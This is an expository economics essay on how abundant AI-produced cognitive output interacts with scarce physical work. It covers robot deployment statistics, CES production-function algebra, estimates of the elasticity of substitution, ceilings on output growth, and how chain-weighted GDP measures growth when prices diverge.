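A more recent explanation is a shortage of training data for robots. Language models learned from the enormous quantity of text people had already written, but nobody had kept a comparable record of the details of physical work, such as how hard fingers press on a wet glass. Robot makers have to produce much of that data themselves.

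The paradox describes the order in which machines have acquired skills, but it gives no dates. Part of it no longer holds, since software now recognises faces and speech very well. Physical work has also not always been the last to be automated. Power looms were replacing weavers long before computers existed, which was possible because every movement was the same. The work that remains hard to automate is handling varied objects in places that nobody has arranged for a machine. When Barnett wrote, a robot that could fully clean an ordinary suburban house still seemed years away.

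### What robots do in late 2026

Most commercial robots do repetitive work, such as welding and painting car bodies or stacking boxes. Factories had 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59 percent of them in China. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 7 percent a year. Manufacturers worldwide still have only 152 robots for every 10,000 employees, according to the federation's *Press Releases* (2026), though South Korea has 1,066.

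Outside factories, businesses bought almost 250,000 service robots in 2025. Nearly half of those move goods, and others clean floors or guide visitors. In homes, robots vacuum floors and mow lawns.

Humanoid robots, which could in principle work in places built for people, are at a much earlier stage. Companies bought about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to the federation's first count, reported in The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). Many went to research institutions or to firms that use them to generate training data, and carmakers' trials involved at most a few dozen robots per plant. Inside Logistics' *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited* reports that the consultancy Interact Analysis counted more than 20,000 produced that year but found only about a tenth in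 real-world use.

In one Chinese workshop, for example, about a dozen humanoid robots load parts for a maker of wheel bearings, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. They needed some 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. In a year the robots completed just over 60,000 parts, which one skilled worker could load in about 250 hours, or six working weeks. City News Service does not expect humanoids to take on wiring, welding or painting in car plants for at least eight years, although fixed robot arms have long done the welding and painting.

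Sales of humanoid robots are growing much faster than those of ordinary industrial robots. Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* (2026). Robots are also starting to do more delicate work outside the laboratory. At one factory in Shanghai, robotic arms guided by vision and touch now plug memory cards into servers.

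## When cheap cognitive output makes physical work a larger share of the economy

Until robots improve, AI can multiply the supply of contracts, software and scan readings while the supply of repaired pipes and bathed patients barely changes. How much richer this makes an economy, and how much of its income goes to physical work, depends largely on cognitive work's initial share of income and on σ, the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical output.

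### A formula for total output

Economists usually combine the two kinds of output in a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, a formula for output from several inputs in which σ is the same at all quantities. Matthew Barnett's essay for Epoch AI and Kording and Marinescu's model both use one. Kording and Marinescu argue that AI grows at the speed of computing while physical capital and labour do not.

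Write C for cognitive output, P for physical output, Y for total output and α for the share of income that goes to cognitive work at the start. Choosing units so that C, P and Y all start at 1 gives

Y = [αC^(−m) + (1 − α)P^(−m)]^(−1/m)

m = (1 − σ)/σ

The number m is positive when the two outputs are complements (σ below 1) and negative when they are substitutes (σ above 1). When σ is exactly 1, m is zero and the formula becomes Y = C^α · P^(1 − α).

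The case of σ = 0.5 is the easiest to picture, because m is then 1 and

Y = 1 / (α/C + (1 − α)/P)

The same formula gives the average speed of a journey with two legs. Suppose a traveller goes 34 kilometres by train and 66 by coach, both at 100 kilometres an hour. If the train becomes ten times as fast, its leg takes 2 minutes instead of 20, but the coach still takes 40. The average speed rises to 144 kilometres an hour, and the coach's share of the travelling time rises from 66 to 95 percent. Even if the train arrived instantly, the average speed could not exceed 152 kilometres an hour. Total output behaves the same way when cognitive output grows and physical output does not, and each leg's share of the travelling time corresponds to an input's share of income.

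### The price of physical output and its share

In a competitive market, buyers pay for a unit of an input what one more unit would add to total output. Differentiating the formula gives

price of P = (1 − α)(Y/P)^(1/σ)

price of C = α(Y/C)^(1/σ)

so the relative price of physical output is

price of P / price of C = ((1 − α)/α) · (C/P)^(1/σ)

Multiplying both sides by P/C turns prices into spending:

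spending on P / spending on C = ((1 − α)/α) · (C/P)^m

physical share = (1 − α) / (1 − α + α(C/P)^(−m))

As C grows, physical output becomes relatively more expensive whatever the value of σ, but whether its share rises depends on how much its relative price increases. Suppose C doubles. If σ is below 1, the relative price of P more than doubles, which outweighs the halving of P per unit of C, so the physical share rises. If σ equals 1, the relative price exactly doubles and the share does not change. If σ is above 1, the relative price less than doubles and the share falls.

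In this example, α is 0.34, the fraction of tasks that Barnett found people could do remotely, and σ is 0.5. If cognitive output rises tenfold while physical output stays the same, the relative price of physical output rises by a factor of 10², or 100. The ratio of physical to cognitive spending goes from 66:34 to 660:34, so the physical share rises from 66 to 95 percent.

Most of the hundredfold rise in the price of physical output relative to cognitive output comes from cognitive output getting cheaper. Measured against total output, a unit of physical output costs about twice as much as before, and a unit of cognitive output costs about a fiftieth as much. An economy that earned $100, with $34 going to cognitive work and $66 to physical work, now earns $144 at the original price level. It spends $7 on ten times as much cognitive output and $137 on the same physical output as before.

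Workers in the 100-worker economy of musicians and car workers could change trades, so productivity alone set the relative price and the quantities adjusted. Here the quantities are fixed, so the price has to adjust, as it would in the early years of a rapid change.

| σ | Physical share after C rises 10-fold | Rise in relative price of P | Y after C rises 10-fold | Y after C rises 1,000-fold | Highest possible Y |
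|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.8% | 2,200-fold | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 100-fold | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 84% | 27-fold | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 71% | 13-fold | 2.1 | 6.1 | 42 |
| 1 | 66% | 10-fold | 2.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 38% | 3-fold | 3.0 | 130 | no limit |

The table assumes α = 0.34 and an unchanged P, and the price column refers to the tenfold rise in C.

The σ = 1 row matters in arguments about the future of labour because a constant physical share can mean a constant income share for workers. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) has a theorem about an economy in which computing power grows without limit and machines take over all cognitive work but cannot do at least one essential physical task. Everyone ends up doing physical work, and at σ = 1 their share of national income settles at the fixed physical share. With any other σ, the physical share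 stops changing only if the ratio of C to P stops changing. It approaches 100 percent for complements, or zero for substitutes, only if that ratio grows without limit.

### The ceiling on output

When σ is below 1, C^(−m) shrinks towards zero as C grows, and the cognitive term drops out of the formula. What remains is

highest possible Y = (1 − α)^(−σ/(1 − σ)) · P

Since P starts at 1, the factor in front of it is the most by which unlimited cognitive output can multiply total output. With α at 0.34, that factor is about 1.2 at σ = 0.3, 1.5 at 0.5, 2.6 at 0.7 and 42 at 0.9. When σ is 1 or higher, the increase has no upper limit.

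How soon output nears its ceiling also depends on σ. At σ = 0.3, a tenfold rise in cognitive output already captures nearly the whole gain, and further increases add almost nothing. At σ = 0.9, a thousandfold rise takes output to only 6.1 times its starting level and a millionfold rise to about 16 times, still far below the ceiling of 42. Economists who assume σ = 0.5 and those who assume 0.9 would therefore make fairly similar predictions for the first tenfold rise (1.4 against 2.1) but very different ones for extreme abundance. The evidence on σ is thin, and this matters most for forecasts of extreme abundance.

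The ceiling is a multiple of physical output, P, so if P doubles, the ceiling does too, whether the cause is better tools, more workers or robots. Some of the extra cognitive output could go into designing those tools. The formula has no term for that, so the result would appear as a rise in P.

α is less certain than the figure of 0.34 suggests, because Barnett's figure is a fraction of tasks and the formula needs a share of income. Jones and Tonetti get a similar number by taking labour's share of GDP to be two-thirds and supposing that half of this pays for cognitive work, which gives one-third. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a much broader definition of cognitive work that includes all management, professional, sales and office occupations, and so covers nurses and surgeons. These occupations employ 62.4 percent of American workers.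 Their model assumes that labour receives 60 percent of income and that pay is equal across occupations, which puts the cognitive share of income at about 37 percent. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 1.5 for the first two values of α and 1.6 for the last, so the choice of σ matters far more than which of these estimates is used.

But when α is a share of all income, not just wages, P has to stand for everything else that earns income, including machines, buildings and land. A rising physical share then goes partly to the people who own those things.

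### Jones's rule and infinite software

In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, Jones expressed the ceiling as a rule of thumb that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by that task's share of GDP. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so infinite software would make Americans only about 2 percent richer. More exactly, if the task's share is s, GDP is multiplied by 1/(1 − s), or 1.0204 for software.

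The general formula in Jones and Tonetti's paper is

GDP with infinite output of the task / GDP now = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

This is the same ceiling with s in place of α. The rule holds only at σ = 0.5, where the formula's exponent is 1. For a small share, the gain is roughly s × σ/(1 − σ). Infinite software would raise GDP by 0.7 percent at σ = 0.25 and by 6 percent at σ = 0.75.

For large shares, the verbal version of the rule understates the gain even at σ = 0.5. If s is one third, 1/(1 − s) is 1.5, so the gain is 50 percent rather than 33 percent. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to cognitive work with that share. GDP is multiplied by 1.14 at σ = 0.25 and by 3.38 at σ = 0.75. At their preferred value of σ = 0.3, the gain is 19 percent (they print 18).

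Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's essay by the managing editor of the journal that published it, also gives 19 percent, but wrongly describes it as the gain from replacing half of all inputs. The figure is the gain from replacing half of labour, or a third of all inputs. Replacing half of all inputs would raise GDP by about 35 percent at the same σ.

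Is it plausible that infinite software would be worth so little? Jones points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, and nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. (That remaining task is cognitive, so weak links need not be physical.)

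The 2 percent figure is easier to dispute than the algebra. Jones and Tonetti base it on the publishing industries, which include software companies and accounted for less than 1.7 percent of GDP in 2021. These industries exclude programmers who work for banks and carmakers. More importantly, unlimited software would be used for more tasks than software does today. If it also took over bookkeeping and claims processing, the s in the formula would have to include the income now paid for those tasks. The rule gives the value of perfecting a fixed set of tasks, so the accuracy of its answer depends on which tasks are included.

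### When displaced workers move to physical work

The argument so far assumes that nobody changes jobs. But if AI does all the cognitive work, the people who used to do it can do something else, and physical work becomes scarce.

Suppose the workforce is divided in the same proportions as income, with 34 percent of workers in cognitive jobs. If they all move and are as productive in their new trades as the people already there, the physical workforce grows from 66 to 100 percent of all workers, and P rises by a factor of 1/0.66, or about 1.5. The ceiling rises by the same factor:

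highest possible Y with full reallocation = (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is about 2.3, compared with 1.5 if no workers move. Moving workers raises the ceiling from 1.2 to 1.8 at σ = 0.3, and from 2.6 to 4.0 at σ = 0.7. Jones and Tonetti derive the same expression for labour productivity when automation concentrates a given workforce on fewer tasks. Moving workers helps even at σ = 0, where cognitive and physical output are useful only in fixed proportions. Extra cognitive output then adds nothing by itself, but the freed workers can still raise total output by half.

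Barnett assumes that only about half of the displaced workers switch. He finds that American GDP could then roughly double at σ = 0.5 if the number of remote workers, nearly all of them digital, rose by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The formula gives a ceiling of 1.9 for that case. The ceiling is also 1.9 if all the displaced workers switch but are half as productive as experienced workers, which may be more realistic for an accountant in the first years as an electrician.

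New electricians also need vans, tools and buildings to wire. Jones and Tonetti divide income into thirds, for cognitive labour, other labour and capital. If these are three separate inputs with σ = 0.5 between them, and all the cognitive workers move to physical work, the physical workforce doubles but the capital stock does not. Output can then rise to at most 2 times its original level, because in the average-speed formula one leg takes no time, one takes half as long as before and one is unchanged. If the workers did not move, the limit would be 1.5 times.

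AI will probably not take over all cognitive tasks at once, and as long as some remain, many displaced workers can stay in cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues calculate how many would have to leave it. In their model, which also uses a σ of 0.5, making a cognitive task 1 percent cheaper raises demand for it by only half a percent, so when AI makes workers more productive at a task, it frees some of their labour for other tasks. Fully automating a task frees all of it. As the economy grows, the tasks that AI has not touched, including cognitive ones, need more people.

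In their most extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. By their formula, for pay to become equal again, employment would have to grow by about 39 percent outside the cognitive occupations and fall by about 23 percent inside them. The decline is only about half the share of cognitive work that AI takes over, because the other displaced workers move to cognitive tasks that still need people.

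Workers take time to move from cognitive to physical work, and while unemployed they add to neither kind of output. In the employment records Korinek and colleagues used, 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job between 2010 and 2019 found it outside the cognitive occupations. The share was 28 percent for sales and office workers but only 10 percent for managers and professionals. Moving would presumably be harder if much of the office workforce tried it at once, before employers elsewhere had created the jobs. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030. For some years, the ceiling would therefore be closer to the figure for an economy in which nobody moves than to 2.3.

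### Producers, shoppers and rising incomes

A single σ for the whole economy combines two kinds of substitution. Producers can change how they make something, as when a hospital buys better scheduling software and employs fewer porters. Consumers can change what they buy, as when a family watches a computer-generated film at home instead of going to a restaurant.

Consumers can make the economy's σ high even if no producer can substitute one kind of work for the other. For example, a film and a home repair might each cost $100. The film takes $90 of cognitive work and $10 of physical work, the repair takes the reverse, and neither mix can change. At first people buy equal numbers of each, so physical work gets half of all spending. Then the price of cognitive work halves, so a film costs $55 and a repair $95.

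If people kept buying films and repairs in equal numbers, the physical share would rise to 67 percent. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between films and repairs were 0.5, people would shift slightly towards films and the physical share would rise to 62 percent. If σ were 2, they would buy about three films for every repair, and the physical share would fall to 46 percent. In that case, an economist who saw only the totals would calculate a σ of about 1.2 between cognitive and physical work, even though σ is zero for every producer. Studies of factories or hospitals alone would miss this shift in what people buy, which happens only where people accept a film in place of a repair, as a family with a leaking roof would not.

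When people get richer, they change what they buy even if prices stay the same. This is called an income effect, and it is separate from substitution. When a family's income doubles, its spending on restaurants and home help may more than double, while its spending on bread hardly changes. The CES function rules this out because it assumes that people who are twice as rich buy exactly twice as much of everything at given prices. The spending formula that Duernecker and colleagues used for services allows for income effects through the exponent ε on the standard of living. If the formula is applied to physical and cognitive output, ε is positive when richer people shift their spending towards physical output and negative when they shift it towards cognitive output.

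Income effects can keep the physical share up even when the two outputs are substitutes. Suppose σ is 1.2, the relative price of physical output rises tenfold, and incomes double. Substitution alone would cut the physical share from 66 to 55 percent. Bringing it back to 66 would take a strong income effect, with ε, the gap between the two income responses, at about 0.7. In the American household surveys that compared stagnant with progressive services, the gap was closer to 0.1, which would lift the share only from 55 to 57 percent. However, those categories do not correspond to physical and cognitive work, and families much richer than today's might spend quite differently.

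Estimating σ from past changes in shares requires separating the effect of prices from the effect of income. Barnett uses American farming's shrinking share to illustrate a σ below 1. But part of that decline was an income effect, since richer families spend a smaller fraction of their budgets on food even when its price stays the same. Attributing the whole decline to cheaper food would make the estimate of σ too low. The same error could arise with nursing or restaurant meals, where spending may have risen because people became richer, not because they had no substitute.

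## How far cognitive work can stand in for physical work

The amount by which abundant cognitive output can enrich an economy depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between cognitive and physical output. Nobody has measured this σ directly, so most researchers pick a value. For example, Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 between tasks in general, and Korinek and colleagues use 0.5. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), which models growth in an economy where every machine needs a person or an AI system to operate it, assumes a value below 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses exactly 1 for scientific research, with a weight of 0.7 on cognitive effort and 0.3 on physical inputs.

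The results depend on these choices. In the research model, AI could make technology advance ten times as fast even if physical inputs never grew, but cognitive effort would have to rise about 80-fold, compared with about 22-fold if research needed no physical inputs. If σ is 0.5 and the weights stay the same, no amount of cognitive effort could speed up progress more than about 2.5 times.

### Evidence from the pandemic

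Barnett's 2025 essay for Epoch AI tries to estimate σ using evidence from the spring of 2020, when roughly a third of American workers switched to working from home. Barnett reasons that output should have collapsed if remote and in-person work were strong complements. Many economists also believed that people in cities are productive because they meet face to face, which was another reason to expect a collapse. American GDP fell by 9.2 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. This was a severe recession but a smaller one than many had predicted, and Barnett thinks much of it happened because millions of people stopped working altogether.

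A rough calculation shows how to infer σ from a fall in output. In a hypothetical economy, 34 of every 100 workers do remote work and earn 34 percent of income. If 33 of the other 66 switch to remote work, the CES formula gives a fall in output of 33 percent when σ is 0.5, 20 percent when it is 1, 9 percent when it is 2.4 and 2 percent when it is 10. A smaller fall therefore implies a higher σ. Barnett fitted the formula to American data going back to 2008 and got 12.9. He warns that this estimate is fragile and rests on one country, and concludes only that σ is probably well above 1.

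In this calculation workers change what they do, but most people who went home in 2020 changed only where they did it. An accountant working from home was still doing accounts. Nurses and warehouse workers could not work from home, so they either carried on in person or stopped. The tasks that moved online were also the ones best suited to it, so their success is weak evidence about the tasks that did not move. The government was also spending enormous sums to support incomes and demand, which the fitted formula leaves out. And GDP may not have captured a decline in quality, as Barnett himself says of doctors who saw their patients by video. All of these problems make σ look higher than it is.

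Barnett anticipates the first objection, that output may have held up because a large share of work could always have been done remotely, and σ had little to do with it. He replies that his conclusion survives, since a larger share of remote work gives AI more to take over. This reply supports the direction of the effect he predicts, but not its size. With σ at 0.5 and nobody changing jobs, cognitive work would have to earn 90 percent of all income before an unlimited supply of it could raise output tenfold. If every displaced worker moved successfully into physical work, the figure would still be 68 percent. Even the jobs that Dingel and Neiman classed as possible to do from home earn less than half of all wages.

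### Graduates and groceries

Because the pandemic data are so open to dispute, Barnett also looks at pairs of inputs that economists have studied more closely. One pair is skilled and unskilled labour, which studies usually separate by whether workers went to college. A review of 682 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between them, from 72 studies, found that most lie between 1 and 3. It also found that low estimates were more likely to be published, and that correcting for this would put the true value near 4.

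This is better evidence than the pandemic, but it concerns skilled and unskilled workers rather than cognitive and physical work. Nurses and surgeons are skilled workers whose jobs are largely physical, while many clerks without degrees do only cognitive work. More importantly, employers can replace unskilled workers with skilled ones partly because skilled workers can also do physical tasks such as stacking shelves, which a language model cannot do.

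Barnett uses food as a pessimistic lower bound. Someone who is starving has little use for a cheaper refrigerator, but as people get richer they do trade off better food against other things, and economists often set σ between food and everything else at about 0.5. There is little evidence for this value. It comes from work on monetary policy in developing countries, where economists needed a number for how poor households respond to food prices and chose one between roughly 0.3 and 0.6. There is also no reason why σ between cognitive and physical work couldn't be lower than σ for food. It may be harder for a hospital to replace a porter with software than for a family to eat less meat and buy more clothes.

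If the remote workforce expands 100- to 1,000-fold, GDP only doubles when σ is 0.5, but Barnett estimates that it grows more than tenfold when σ is 10. (The CES formula gives about 30-fold for a 100-fold expansion and 300-fold for a 1,000-fold expansion.) Over a decade, a doubling means growth of about 7 percent a year, and a tenfold rise means more than 25 percent. Barnett considers the tenfold rise probable and a hundredfold rise possible. Ten billion digital workers would need the computing power of about 250 million Nvidia H100 chips, which he thinks the world could have in the early 2030s.

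### Accountants and bricklayers

Even if the pandemic estimate were right and σ were about 10 today, it might not stay at 10 while cognitive output grows a thousandfold. The CES formula treats σ as constant, but σ for a whole economy results from what many firms and customers do, and it can change as their behavior changes.

An economy with only two trades can show this. Each dollar's worth of accounting takes 75 cents of cognitive work and 25 cents of physical work, such as cleaning the office and maintaining the computers. Each dollar's worth of bricklaying takes 25 cents of cognitive work and 75 cents of physical work. These proportions are fixed. Of every $100, customers initially spend $34 on accounting and $66 on bricklaying, so cognitive work earns $42 and physical work $58. Suppose also that customers see accounting and bricklaying as interchangeable. This is plainly unrealistic,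 but σ can start out very high only if customers switch very easily between the two.

If cognitive output grows while physical work stays at $58 worth, bricklayers and their labourers go to work for the accounting firms, where each hour of physical work supports three times as much output.

| Cognitive output, as a multiple of its starting level | Accounting | Bricklaying | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
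| 1 | $34 | $66 | $100 |
| 2 | $97 | $45 | $142 |
| 3 | $160 | $24 | $184 |
| 4 | $223 | $3 | $226 |
| 10 | $232 | $0 | $232 |
| 1,000 | $232 | $0 | $232 |

All amounts are at the original prices. At first, each extra dollar's worth of cognitive work adds a full dollar to output. By the time cognitive output has slightly more than quadrupled, no bricklaying is left and all $58 of physical work is in accounting. Since accounting needs 25 cents of physical work per dollar of output, output stops growing at $58/0.25, or $232.

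The same thing happens if customers are a little fussier. For two trades whose firms are equally flexible, σ for the whole economy is a weighted average:

σ = v · (σ between the trades' products) + (1 − v) · (σ inside each firm)

The weight v measures how much the trades differ in their reliance on cognitive work. It is the sales-weighted variance of the cognitive share across trades, divided by α(1 − α), where α is the cognitive share of the whole economy. It would be 0 if both trades used the same mix, in which case customers' choices between them would not affect the economy's σ, and 1 if one trade were purely cognitive and the other purely physical. Here v starts at 0.23, so with a σ of 44 between the two products and 0.01 inside each firm, the economy's σ starts at about 10.

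As customers abandon bricklaying, leaving only one trade, v falls towards zero and σ falls from 10 to 0.01. Output levels off at about 2.3 times its starting level. An economist who estimated σ at the start and applied the CES formula would have predicted that the thousandfold expansion would raise output about 380-fold.

The severity of the bottleneck depends on how much physical work the most cognitive trade still needs. If accounting needed 1 cent of physical work per dollar of output instead of 25, and bricklaying needed 99 cents, total output could rise more than fiftyfold even if each firm's mix of physical and cognitive work stayed fixed. A product that needed no physical work, and that people would accept in place of everything else, would remove the limit on output. Software comes closest, but someone still has to build and repair the servers it runs on.

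So the model proves that σ can be high today even if the ceiling is low. It does not show that the ceiling is low, and its figure of 44 is unrealistic for real customers. But its two channels, substitution inside firms and shifts between them, are standard economics. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) uses the same division to estimate σ between capital and labour in American manufacturing from data on individual plants. *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2018) derives general formulas for economies in which many kinds of producers buy from one another.

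An influential calibration of such a network to American data uses a σ of 0.9 for consumers choosing among industries' products, 0.5 between a firm's own labour and capital and the inputs it buys, and 0.001 among those bought inputs. If similar values apply to substitution between cognitive and physical work, the overall σ is an average of numbers below 1, so it starts below 1 rather than at 10.

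### What firms do when an input becomes dearer

The lowest of those numbers goes back to Atalay (2017), in *How Important Are Sectoral Shocks?*. The method relies on spending shares. When lumber becomes dearer relative to the other things furniture makers buy, they can either use less of it or pay up. If σ is below 1, lumber's share of their spending on inputs rises:

percentage change in share = (1 − σ) × percentage change in relative price

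In four industries that Atalay plots, including furniture, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of the main input went with an average rise of 0.85 percent in its share of spending, which implies a σ of 0.15. This pattern could mislead if something else, such as a change in the industry's technology, moved both prices and purchases, so Atalay also used price changes that followed from swings in military spending, which change demand for some goods for reasons unrelated to how firms make furniture. With this method, the estimate of σ among bought inputs was about −0.1. A negative value makes no economic sense in this model, but the margin of error includes values up to about 0.2. Between bought inputs as a whole and a firm's own labour and capital, the estimates were 0.8 to 0.9, with margins so wide that values well above 1 remain possible.

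Newer estimates of σ are somewhat higher and vary widely. Gosselin (2026), in *Sector-Specific Substitution and the Effect of Sectoral Shocks*, used data from 1997 to 2024 and allowed for imports, which Atalay had left out. Gosselin estimated a single σ of 0.29 for all industries. When estimated separately for each industry, σ is below 1 in 62 of 66. It is 0.05 for hospitals, 0.21 for nursing homes and other residential care, 0.24 for restaurants and 0.46 for construction. It is 0.50 for legal services, 0.85 for computer systems design, and 0.99 for publishing, which includes software. Three of the four industries above 1 are housing, insurance and social assistance, whose accounts do not reflect well how inputs are turned into output.

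These σs suggest that cheaper cognitive services would do little to replace the physical inputs a hospital buys. Cheaper scan readings, for example, do not let it buy fewer bandages. But the σs describe how a firm swaps one purchase for another, such as steel for plastic or electricity for legal advice, and they leave out its own staff. A hospital's nurses and porters, who do most of its physical work, are in the other category, which is poorly measured. The estimates also come from changes over a single year, and a firm can rarely rebuild its operations that quickly. Atalay's estimates for bought inputs were somewhat higher over two years than over one.

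### Time to redesign

In the early 1990s, India made lasting cuts to its tariffs on imported goods, and cut them much more for some goods than for others. *Intermediate Input Substitutability* (Peter and Ruane, 2026) tracks how Indian factories adjusted. Over the long run, they substituted readily among eight broad types of material, with a σ significantly above 1. Over shorter periods, or when the price changes were temporary, σ was much lower. These findings are therefore compatible with Atalay's. A factory with machines built for steel keeps buying steel when its price rises for a year, but it may choose machines built for aluminium when it replaces them.

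This only partly supports a high σ between cognitive and physical work. An earlier version of the study, *The Aggregate Importance of Intermediate Input Substitutability* (2022), also looked at broader categories and found long-run values of σ below 1 between energy, materials and services, and between bought inputs and a factory's own labour and capital. Cognitive and physical work are more like design work and steel, which do different jobs, than like steel and aluminium, which can do the same job.

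Even so, thinking can save physical effort, and firms have had little reason to find out how much while thinking was expensive. A delivery company with better route planning can drop off more parcels with the same number of drivers. The January 2026 LessWrong forum post *the economy is a graph not a pipeline*, by someone who has worked as a manufacturing engineer, argues that economies respond to large changes by finding ways around whatever holds back growth. During industrialisation, factories and farms competed for workers. Farm machinery reduced the number of workers farms needed, so factories could hire more people than they could have if farming methods had stayed the same. The post concludes that estimates of a ceiling are reasonable for small changes but fail for large ones.

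A commenter on the post replied that the economy is too tightly connected for this. Nearly every product depends, directly or through a supplier, on staples such as steel, concrete and copper wire, so shortages are hard to work around. The engineer conceded that the ceiling would hold at first, but gave examples of how design can remove awkward manual work. Electric-car makers replace some flexible cables, which people have to fit by hand, with rigid metal strips that a machine can stack and bolt. Refrigerator makers inject foam into the cavity, so nobody has to handle floppy sheets of insulation.

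These examples give only limited support for a high σ. The rigid strips let machines do the physical work, which counts as a rise in physical output, P, in the CES formula. Route planning is closer to true substitution, because the physical work gets done in fewer hours with no new machine. But once the vans take the shortest routes, a thousand times more planning saves nothing. σ is higher when firms have more time to redesign what they do, but it falls as cognitive work becomes more abundant, because firms use up the easy savings first. AI is getting cheaper so quickly that cognitive work could become extremely abundant well before most firms have replaced their buildings and equipment.

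Customers may also shift their spending towards products that take a lot of cognitive work. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, a forum essay, argues that richer people spend more on things that are valuable for their weight, such as computer chips and medical devices, and that the hard part of making these is often design and coordination. Someone who already has a house and a car may prefer a better cancer treatment to a second house. If so, spending would move towards such products, as it moved towards accounting in the two-trade economy, and the physical work left in them would again set the limit. Chips support this argument less well in one respect, because the factories that make them are among the most expensive buildings in the world.

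On this evidence, σ seems more likely to be below 1 for the first few years, and it could be near or somewhat above 1 over a decade or two. There is little evidence that it would stay at the 10 that Barnett uses through a thousandfold expansion.

### Data that would narrow the range

The price of cognitive work is now falling sharply, so economists could replace many of these proxies with direct measurements. If cognitive work becomes ten times cheaper relative to physical work, a firm with a σ of 0.5 will cut the ratio of its cognitive to its physical spending by about two-thirds. At a σ of 2, the ratio rises tenfold. Economists could distinguish these cases even with rough data. Distinguishing a σ of 0.9 from 1.1 is much harder, because the ratio falls by a fifth at 0.9 and rises by a quarter at 1.1, and a few new uses for AI could hide the difference.

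Researchers would need to know what firms spend on each kind of task, including tasks done by their own employees. Existing American data are poor for this. The census survey of manufacturers records purchases of materials as one total, as Gosselin points out, and industry accounts combine cognitive and physical work. Payroll records matched to task descriptions and itemised bills for software and AI services would be a start.

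Economists would also need firms that face different prices for reasons unrelated to their own technology, as Indian factories did after the tariff cuts. Licensing rules might create such differences. If one state let software sign off on routine X-rays five years before its neighbour did, economists could compare how many nurses, porters and scanners hospitals in the two states used per patient after one year and after five. Household surveys could show how customers respond, provided economists separate the effect of lower prices from that of higher incomes.

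No single estimate of σ would settle what happens under extreme abundance, because σ may fall as cognitive output grows. The physical share of costs in the most cognitive industries is worth tracking. In the two-trade economy, accounting firms raise the share of their spending that goes to physical work from a quarter to nearly all. If software companies' costs shift in the same direction, towards electricity, buildings and the people who maintain them, the economy is nearing the ceiling.

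## What GDP growth measures when prices move far apart

As an economy nears its ceiling, cognitive output can keep doubling while real GDP growth falls towards zero. Forecasts usually express AI's economic effects in percentage points of that growth rate, so their meaning depends on how statisticians calculate it when one part of the economy becomes far cheaper than the rest.

### How statisticians add up different products

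GDP is the money value of what a country produces in a year, and real GDP is the same total with price changes removed. Removing them is easy for one product but harder for several, because the result can depend on which year's prices are used. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American figures, gives an example in *Estimating Methods* (2023). In the first year, people buy 10 apples at 20 cents each and 30 oranges at 10 cents each. In the second, they buy 20 apples at 25 cents and 20 oranges at 20 cents. Output rises 20 percent at first-year prices, from $5 to $6, but only about 6 percent at second-year prices, from $8.50 to $9.

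Neither year's prices have a better claim than the other's, so BEA takes the geometric mean of the two results, which is 12.7 percent. It does this for every pair of neighbouring years and multiplies the results together to get growth over longer periods. Economists call this chain-weighting. When prices and quantities change only a little between one calculation and the next, it amounts to

growth of real GDP = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …

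where g is the growth of each product's quantity and s is its current share of spending.

Until 1996 BEA valued every year's output at the prices of one base year. This tended to overstate growth after the base year, a problem that computers had made urgent. The products whose output grew fastest were often those that had become much cheaper, and the old prices gave them too much weight.

### Growth when cognitive output doubles every year

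Suppose, as before, that cognitive work starts with 34 percent of income and σ is 0.5. Cognitive output doubles every year, and physical output stays constant.

| Year | Cognitive output | Cognitive share of spending | Real GDP, weights kept current | Growth | Real GDP at year-0 prices | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 34% | 100 | | 100 | |
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 120 | 20% | 134 | 34% |
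| 2 | 4 | 11% | 134 | 11% | 202 | 51% |
| 3 | 8 | 6% | 142 | 6% | 338 | 67% |
| 4 | 16 | 3% | 147 | 3% | 610 | 80% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.05% | 151 | 0.05% | 34,882 | 100% |

Technology improves as fast in the tenth year as in the first. But a doubling adds to growth in proportion to the cognitive share of spending, and that share nearly halves each year because the price of cognitive output falls faster than its quantity rises. (The fourth column assumes that statisticians update the weights continuously. BEA's yearly steps would give 22, 13, 7 and 4 percent for the first four years, since prices move so far within each year that averaging its two ends is only approximate.)

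The same four years of production can count as growth of 510 percent, 47 percent or 3 percent, depending on how output is weighted. The original weights give the highest figure, and applying year-4 prices to the whole period gives the lowest.

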